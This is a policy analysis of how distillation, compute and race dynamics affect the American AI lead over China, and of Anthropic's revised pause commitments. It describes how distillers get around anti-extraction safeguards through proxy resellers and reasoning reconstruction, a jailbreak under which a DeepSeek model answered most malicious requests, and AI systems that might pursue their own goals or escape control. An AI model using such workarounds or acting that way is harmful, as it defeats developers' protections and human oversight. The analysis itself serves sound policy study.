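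The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of the calculation. IFP calibrated it against the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek was training small models and had full access to the large one. A Chinese company that distils Claude is training a large model on the outputs of a rival that tries to stop it, so the gains may be quite different. ChinaTalk reports that other estimates are roughly similar but vary a good deal. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, for example, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

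Small errors in the other inputs also matter. If the true compute ratio is eight to one, compute alone explains a lead of just under ten months, and copying has to account for only about three months of catching up. If the ratio is 32 to one, copying has to account for almost ten months. American companies also hold back some models, so their real lead may be longer than their released models suggest. If it is nine months, copying has to account for only four of the 13 months that compute alone predicts, which is less than IFP attributes to distillation. Then either compute lengthens the lead more than IFP thinks, or distillation shortens it less.

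Copying may not explain all of the missing months. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that distillation is not the only reason Chinese models are excellent, and that there is "real innovation going on". Chinese companies would keep any ground they have gained through better algorithms of their own if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts that they have gained much this way, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. It thinks the total benefit of drafting is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one of the channels.

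IFP's figures also imply that if American companies stopped completely, their lead would last roughly 6.5 to 13 months. A country 13 months behind in compute needs about 13 months to reach today's frontier without copying anything, provided that its chips and methods improve at the usual rate. Chinese companies would probably need less, because they could go on distilling existing models.

### Defences against distillation

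American companies have recently made copying their models harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic classifiers to flag attempts at extraction, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. They did this partly because an exploit discovered in August had given Chinese companies access to the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in fewer than 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. It expects the measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

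These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. It expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes an existing one, a grey market of Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some resellers also sell their users' questions and the model's answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough either, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

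Hiding a model's reasoning protects the leader least in *agentic coding*, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, so nearly everything worth copying is in the reasoning. But a coding model has to edit files and run tests, usually on the customer's own machine, and the customer can record every step. A follower can train on these records, check the code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

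Chinese companies seem to have concentrated on this area. In February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Chinese distillers. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding. Alibaba later exchanged 151 million messages with Claude, mainly on software engineering and long tasks.

The American lead should grow if American companies succeed in restricting distillation and the US government closes loopholes in chip rental. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could then reach nine months. But a follower that can no longer copy the leader would also lose less progress when the leader slows down.

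### Catch-up time after the leader stops

A working paper by the economist Li Gan, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this dependence into an equation. The follower's speed at any moment is

speed = *a* + *δG*

where *a* is the progress it makes each month through its own research, *G* is the gap between it and the leader, and *δ* is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes in a month. A follower far behind has a lot to copy, and one that has nearly drawn level has very little.

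Suppose that the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant pace. Own research closes the same amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes the same fraction of whatever is left. The follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is progress from diffusion divided by progress from own research at the moment when the leader stops.

The formula is easier to use with the lead in it. Let *f* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion when the leader stops, and measure the lead as the gap divided by the follower's speed at that moment. Then *δ* equals *f* divided by the lead, 1 + *u* equals 1 / (1 − *f*), and

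catch-up time = lead × −ln(1 − *f*) / *f*

The table applies this to a lead of seven months.

| Share of progress from diffusion (*f*) | Months' worth of progress still missing after 7 months | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 months |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | About 14 months |

When *f* is 0.8, the follower makes a fifth of its progress through its own research. Seven months after the leader stops, the follower has closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Diffusion now contributes less than a third of what it did at first, and the follower's total speed has fallen to about 45% of its original level. It takes another seven months to close the rest of the gap. If the leader in the two-company example stopped until the follower caught up, *d* would be 2.7 months with *f* at 0.5 and about seven months with *f* at 0.8.

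The value of *f* is therefore crucial, and nobody has measured it. It can't be taken from IFP's estimate that distillation halves the distance between the two countries, because that is different from supplying half of the follower's progress each month. But the limits on catch-up time from IFP's figures suggest that *f* is below about 0.8. At that value, a lead of 6.5 months stretches to 13, and a follower that can still copy old models ought to need less than 13 months.

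Gan himself uses 81%, which he calculated from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than from data. The example has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and he calculated how dependent the follower must be for both to hold. In his full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and as its models become better at research. For such a follower to take 12 months to catch up, its own research must start out very slow, at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Diffusion then supplies 81% of the follower's early progress and closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

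The 12 months are thus an assumption of the model, and the share of the follower's progress they attribute to diffusion depends heavily on the size of the lead. With the simpler formula, a catch-up time of 12 months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of that progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. Gan, the paper's only author, describes its numbers as a scenario. The equation is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and in which direction.

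Gan's model also shows that a leader that slows without stopping may never lose its place. It stays ahead as long as it makes at least as much progress each month as the follower makes without copying. Under the earlier rule that cuts the leader's speed by a quarter when the follower is six months behind, the leader lost its place to an independent follower in month 24. If half of the follower's progress comes from diffusion instead, the gap shrinks from six months' worth of progress towards three, but no further. The leader reaches the dangerous level in month 32, and the follower about four months later. But the lead has shrunk, so the leader would have less time if it then had to stop.

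This reassurance applies to followers with much less compute than the leader. Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. It catches up with a stopped leader in 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. Such a follower looks more like an American rival than a Chinese one, so a company that pauses alone may lose its lead over domestic rivals even sooner than the size of that lead suggests.

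### Followers that rely less on the leader

A follower's research capacity can grow while the measured gap stays the same. In Gan's example, both countries stop, and then the follower secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumes at once, 8.6 months if it waits 12 months, and 5.7 months if it waits 24. Neither side's models improve during the wait, but Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the follower has far more of it when it resumes.

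Chinese compute may not grow that fast. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese companies rely on foreign data centres for much of what they use. The US government has recently tightened the rules on renting computing power. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the tighter rules last, Chinese research could slow for reasons unrelated to American pacing.

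China could also get more out of the chips it already has. In April ChinaTalk estimated that the country had as much computing power as 2.5 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, but this is divided among many companies. If the government made them pool it and the strongest developer ended up with four times as much as before, on IFP's figures that developer would gain 6.5 months, as much as from all the distillation. In *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could concentrate their chips this much, because they compete so fiercely, but so far they have had little reason to try.

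Copied coding ability is a more immediate problem because AI research is mostly software work. A follower that copies a good coding model can use it for its own research, even after the leader stops. In Gan's model, a developer's research becomes ten times as productive between the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Copying before a pause can therefore make a follower less dependent on the leader during it.

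### Dependence and the timing of a slowdown

If followers slow down along with the leader, the leader can slow for longer while losing the same amount of lead. This strengthens the case for slowing early only if followers would slow down more in response now than in the late period. Suppose that the leader can slow for two months for each month of lead it gives up, in either period. The factor of two cancels out of the break-even, and early slowing is again the better choice only when *w* is greater than *p*. The lower threshold of half of *p* holds if followers depend on the leader now and will not depend on it at all in the late period. If each month of lead given up allows two months of slowing now and one and a half later, the threshold is three-quarters of *p*.

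Followers may come to depend less on the leader. Chinese developers will have more compute and better coding models, and American companies are making distillation harder. Those companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves once the models can do research, which would leave outsiders unable to query them.

The recent trend has been toward greater dependence on the leader. As American companies raised the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning from a twentieth to more than half, they produced more abilities that are much harder to discover than to copy. If this continues and defences against copying fail, followers could be more dependent in a year than they are today, which would favour saving the lead for a later slowdown. If the late period is as close as Amodei fears, dependence will hardly have time to change, and the choice between slowing early and slowing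 late has to rest on other grounds.

### Whether followers would have taken the same path

The argument that someone else will build it anyway assumes that others already know what to build, which one commenter in the 2023 forum debate doubted. He wrote that if OpenAI had not invested so heavily in language models, other companies might not have scaled them up for many years. He recalled that many academics were very sceptical of the idea at the time, and that neural networks had been out of fashion for long periods. Work on large systems also attracts talent and teaches engineers how to build them, so if the leading companies had stopped, others might not have followed the same route later.

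DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, may be an example of a follower whose progress depends on the leader's. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, decided to bet on language models because of ChatGPT. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what a company would have done. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, which also suggests that it was following OpenAI, but could also mean that it was already close to a similar model.

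Followers have already learned from the leader's past examples, so a slowdown in 2026 can withhold only future ones. Every serious developer now knows that large language models work, that they improve when they reason at length, and that they can do much of a programmer's job. Future examples could matter a great deal if the next advance needs a new idea, but much less if it needs only more compute applied to known methods.

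Some Chinese companies are already trying to advance without copying the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil models from other companies. *The Imitation Trap* mentions a report that he did so to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost attributes the ban to his belief that distillation can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever let a company overtake. If American defences against distillation push other Chinese companies to the same conclusion, those companies may do worse for a year or two, but after that an American slowdown would slow them less.

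## What a narrow lead does to developers' safety choices

A saved lead helps only if the leader eventually uses it for safety work, however fast followers move. This is the second of the two conditions in *p*, the chance that a month saved today survives until the late period and then goes to safety work. People who want to protect the lead usually assume that a developer will be careful if it is far ahead and cut corners if a rival is close behind. The best-known formal model of an AI race supports this assumption. A newer model, in which developers can watch each other and change speed, partly reverses the result.

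### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

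A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin *Δ*. The runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back as long as it gains nothing by overtaking, and the safest the leader can then afford to be is

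*s* = *Δ* / *e*

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

Suppose complete safety delays a team by six months. A three-month lead is then a *Δ* of 0.5. With enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an even chance of causing a disaster. With a two-week lead, it chooses about 0.08, and disaster is almost certain. If enmity is only 0.5, a three-month lead is enough for the leader to choose complete safety, because the runner-up has less reason to take a risk to win.

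This is the argument for protecting a lead in its purest form. The formula shows how much safety a lead allows, but the model assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety. In the model, winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader has no use for its spare capability except to make its system safer. A real company could use it to win customers or to get further ahead.

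Having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. More knowledge usually makes it more dangerous too. The table gives the model's chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2. A *μ* of 2 means that capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the amount of capability a team gives up to be fully safe.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
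|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind drops most of its precautions. Knowing it is far ahead makes a leader more careful, but safety has an upper limit, so the extra caution doesn't offset the risk added when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own. They also found that extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others.

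In this model, an uneven slowdown that lets followers narrow the gap makes the leader less careful. But each team chooses its safety level once and never sees how the others respond.

### When a leader lets its rival catch up

Real developers can change speed in any month while watching each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

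Neither firm faces any danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard that rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up with it.

The firms care only about profit. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down more readily.

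Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile depends on where the firms stand:

- A firm that is behind always races.
- A firm that is ahead runs to a distance above the threshold that it chooses for its own profit, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The distance may be zero, in which case it slows at once, and in some positions it prefers never to stop.
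- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move along it at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are a little above it they both pause, and if they are far above it they both race.

A profile is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Whether either profile is stable depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold as profitable as it is under the real, changing hazard.

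| Effective hazard | Stable profiles |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only; tied firms can't keep to the threshold for good |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms prefer to race despite the danger. The upper limit is what a firm loses by holding back while its rival races. It is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm in either case, so a firm that slows down gives up its own growth without the benefit of a slower rival. If the rival will never slow, restraint is worthwhile only when the hazard is above this limit.

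Between the limits, the leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen after the follower catches up. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, where a firm at full speed advances by 1 per period. Continuing to race is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. Slowing to the threshold's speed is worth 0.370 if both firms pace once they are level, but only 0.340 if they both race. In this example, the leader therefore does better by slowing only if it expects the follower to pace too.

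A leader may therefore choose to let its rival catch up. Restraint can hold best in a tie, even though a tie is the worst position in *Racing to the Precipice*, because neither firm has a lead to defend and each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can keep both firms on the threshold permanently whenever they do at least as well pacing together as racing together.

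At hazards between the limits, however, a narrow lead makes the leader willing to slow down. If a leader with a small lead lets the follower catch up, the two firms soon reach the tie in which both hold back, whereas a leader with a large lead would lose its advantage gradually over a long time before reaching that tie. In the same example, a leader with a lead of 0.5 would get 0.337 from letting the follower catch up, which is less than it would get from racing. The two options are worth the same at a lead of about 0.29.

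This result depends on the firms largely agreeing about the danger. In the model, both know where the threshold is and how fast the hazard grows above it, and a company that wrongly thinks the hazard is low will race. The leader also cannot speed up safety research, so a pause only allows time for work that would have happened anyway. If safety is already far behind the frontier, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing profile, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster or firms are more patient.

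### Hidden models

Restraint between tied firms depends on each seeing what the other does. In a variant of the model, a rival sees a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can build a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g* before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, and can hold at any lag if it is above the upper limit. If the hazard is between the limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing holds only when the lag before each firm can see what the other has built is short enough. The smaller the hazard, the shorter the lag must be. With the earlier numbers, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 0.6 of a period at a constant hazard of 0.9, and less than a tenth of a period at 0.6.

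American companies often keep finished models in-house for months, so this lag is a practical problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal research could shorten or remove it. Giving evaluators this access is also the first step of Amodei's plan. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, the evaluators would both check a company's safety work and make its restraint visible to rivals.

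That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing a rival's capability usually increases the danger. The effect depends on whether a developer can respond to its rival's moves. If it chooses only once, learning that a rival is close only tempts it to cut corners. A developer that can respond can use the same knowledge to punish a rival for speeding up, which makes speeding up less attractive. AI companies can adjust month by month, so the second case usually describes them better. It may not when they are close to a decisive system, since the first company to finish might leave its rival no time to respond.

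### More rivals and a nearer prize

Restraint gets harder with more than two companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies competing for a commercial prize that earlier companies are more likely to win, while a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. For a company to find one more month of delay worthwhile, that month must reduce the cumulative hazard by 5.0 percentage points with two companies, 8.3 with three, and 10.6 with four. If a common rule slowed all of them together, a reduction of a quarter of a point would be enough, because none would lose the prize by delaying. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at an assumed speed, so the relative sizes of these numbers are more informative than their absolute sizes.

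Gan's formula can also be used to estimate how much a wide lead reduces the leader's incentive to hurry. When three companies are level, moving a month faster raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning the prize. If the company is already a year ahead of the other two, moving a month faster still adds about 2.1%. A year's lead, which is longer than any American company has over another, therefore removes only about a sixth of the commercial incentive to hurry. The incentive persists because winning is never certain in Gan's model, so the leader can always improve its odds, whereas the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* has nothing more to gain once it is sure to win.

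Developers' safety choices also depend on how near the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is close and far larger than anything the developers earn along the way, unsafe development takes over unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%, even though the developers as a group would be better off being safe whenever that chance is above 33%. When the prize is a long way off, earnings along the way matter more, and developers who are safe, or who are safe as long as their rivals are, tend to do better.

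This is a problem for any plan to save the lead for later. The prize is closest in the late period, so a developer that is careful now may be much less willing to slow down when the time comes to use its lead. A greater and more obvious danger would make it more willing, and which effect is stronger depends on how clearly the developer sees the danger.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

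Players earned tokens worth two pence each. If both chose Safe, they got one token each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got two. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 tokens and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 tokens, or £2. Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

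The final analysis covered 338 people.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations), and people who liked to gamble in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

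The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis. The strongest finding was that players copied each other. When a player had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which only one player chose Unsafe, the pattern reversed for that player, who was more likely to choose Unsafe again when further ahead. This situation was not rare, since more than half of all choices were Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that assumes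 race position has the same effect whatever the players chose in the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance. Although the experiment is decent evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other, it is poor evidence that falling behind causes recklessness.

A game like this also leaves out most of what matters in the dispute about leads. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and everyone else. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose had little reason to be careful, which may explain some of the trailing players' behaviour. Nobody could pause, make an agreement or bring in an inspector. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Participants played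 for £2 over nine or ten rounds and, unlike AI developers, had no boards, investors or safety teams.

The finding in the paper's title is about followers. If it holds up, a growing lead makes the developer behind more reckless, so protecting the leader's margin could make the leader more careful but its pursuers less careful.

### Anthropic makes its pause conditional

The clearest evidence from practice is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The original version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind its progress (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This requirement applied regardless of what other companies did.

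Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that duty. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

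In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would fall too far behind for its safety work to matter. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning resembles both *Racing to the Precipice* and Stein-Perlman's case against slowing alone.

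On a charitable reading, this is prudent, because a company that is level with its rivals can't delay the frontier alone. If it promised unconditionally to stop, it would lose its influence and the world would gain almost nothing. The old promise may also have made the company less honest about danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible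 for this impression.

Critics read Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise as proof that companies abandon promised caution under competition. Anthropic made the promise when its models were far from the levels that would trigger it, and withdrew it as they got closer. No rival had yet forced the choice, but Anthropic expected that one would. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is and whether that lead is significant. The incentive GovAI describes fits this reading too, because a company that hesitates to declare a danger is already yielding to competition, whatever its policy promises.

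Either reading implies that a company in Anthropic's position won't commit to stopping when a rival is close. This partly supports the people who want to protect the lead, because it is evidence that a narrow lead makes an unconditional pause less likely. But a company that sets a condition for pausing has not promised to pause once the condition is met. At least the framework for that condition outlasted the summer's incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

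Later in the year, Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required. It held back Mythos and then postponed pretraining, though it led its American rivals by only a few months. So a developer with a narrow lead will sometimes give up part of it for safety. But these are choices by one company that describes itself as unusually careful, and there is no comparable evidence about wide leads because no company has had one recently.

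### How *p* depends on the size of the lead

The break-even between early and late slowing assumes that *p* is a single number, which can't be right if a developer's willingness to slow depends on the size of its lead. Suppose a leader with at least three months of lead in the late period has a 70% chance of using it all for safety, and one with less than three months has only a 10% chance. These figures are invented, but a lead condition implies roughly this kind of jump. The table shows how many late months would be lost to a two-month slowdown now, leaving aside theft and other ways of losing a lead.

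| Lead now | Late months that the leader can expect to spend on safety if it waits | The same after a two-month slowdown now | Late months lost for each early month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Slowing early is better when *w*, the value of an early month relative to a late one, exceeds the figure in the last column. A leader with four months should wait even if early months are worth as much as late ones, because slowing early would shrink its lead below the size at which it would stop later. A leader with two months should slow down now unless early months are nearly worthless, since it probably won't use its lead for safety anyway. The case for protecting a lead is strongest when the lead is just large enough to make the developer careful, and weakest when it is already too small to do so.

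If Fudenberg and Koh are right, the last row may be too pessimistic. Companies that are almost level might hold back in the late period even without a lead, provided the hazard is high, they agree that it is, and they can see each other's internal models. The hazard may well be high by then. Reaching agreement and making the models visible would take deliberate work beforehand, which would make late restraint more likely without reducing anyone's lead.

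The American lead over China, at six to nine months, looks like the first row, but a company with a domestic rival two months behind matches the last row. For the national lead, *p* depends on whether American companies would slow down together in the late period, whether through an agreement, a law or monitoring each other. If they would not, a national slowdown today gives up months that they would mostly have spent racing each other.

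## Does it matter more who leads or when dangerous AI arrives?

Even if the leading developer doesn't use its lead to improve safety, the lead may be worth keeping if it stops a worse developer from reaching dangerous AI first. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much worse the next developer would be. If the risk of catastrophe varies a lot between developers, a slowdown that lets a careless company or a hostile government take the lead can do more harm than the delay does good. But only the date of the first dangerous system matters if every developer would fail in the same way.

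### Careful and careless developers

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk varies a great deal, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If he is right, a careful leader would be less likely to cause a disaster itself and would have a head start in preparing for the next developer's system.

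He also believes that a company can influence its rivals to adopt better practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he gives no figures for how often this happens.

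The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with invented numbers. In it, a country rushing to build superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and its rival would have a 60% chance if it got there first. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. Changing the winner alters the risk by 10 percentage points, while getting both countries to slow down lowers it by at least 40.

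Delay therefore seems to matter far more than who wins, but the 10% risk applies only if both countries slow down. A country that slows down alone while its rival rushes ahead faces the 60% risk, and if humanity survives, it must also live in a world its rival runs. So in an uneven slowdown, the leader is better off on these numbers keeping its lead, unless the delay itself makes the rival's system safer.

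In the two-company example, the nine-month rule delays the frontier by six months and puts the follower in the lead. If the follower is 10 points more dangerous than the leader, each month of delay has to cut the risk by about 1.7 points, or 20 points a year, to make up for the change of leader. If the follower is only two points more dangerous, a third of a point a month is enough. So someone can count frontier delay alone without believing that all developers are equally dangerous, as long as they believe the differences are small compared with how much the delay reduces the risk.

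### What an authoritarian lead would add

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the best-developed argument that it matters which country leads. It argues that a Chinese lead would cause harm even if the AI worked exactly as its developers intended. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited how much they could repress, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and Anthropic expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

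Anthropic's military argument is about who gets a new capability first. Its Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic says, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a government can deploy such a new capability in "weeks, not years".

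Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards.

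These findings show that developers differ in how they guard against misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a criminal could still pursue goals of its own. A company may also run tests it doesn't publish. Anthropic competes with the companies it describes and would gain from the policies it recommends, including tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

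Amodei combined these arguments in a September passage that Bauschard quotes. He wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could still dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, longer than their lead today. It thinks a lead of this size would protect national security and leave room for safety measures. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the US and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value.

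But the United States can't use the same month of lead both to deter China and to develop AI more slowly and safely. If it has a 12-month lead and spends nine months on safety, it has three left for deterrence. A longer lead eases this conflict, particularly if it comes from restricting a rival's chips, which doesn't require American companies to go faster. It doesn't remove the conflict, so someone who values the lead mainly for military reasons should be reluctant to spend it on safety, whether early or late.

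### From a better model to domination

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that the harm Amodei expects from a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States needs strong defences and can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei goes straight from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination without explaining how one produces the other. To turn a model's better test scores into drones, someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

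His example of a lead that would matter is having a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor recover from. Anthropic's claim about weeks is most plausible for this kind of attack, because software doesn't have to be manufactured, and least plausible for drone fleets. A Chinese lead of a few months could therefore be dangerous in cyberspace without giving China much of an advantage in the air.

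Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, yet when he turns to China he treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state. That is a little unfair, because Amodei claims that Chinese projects might either lose control of their AI or keep control and use it against democracies. Still, the objection is important because the more likely a developer is to lose control of its AI, the less the developer's intentions matter.

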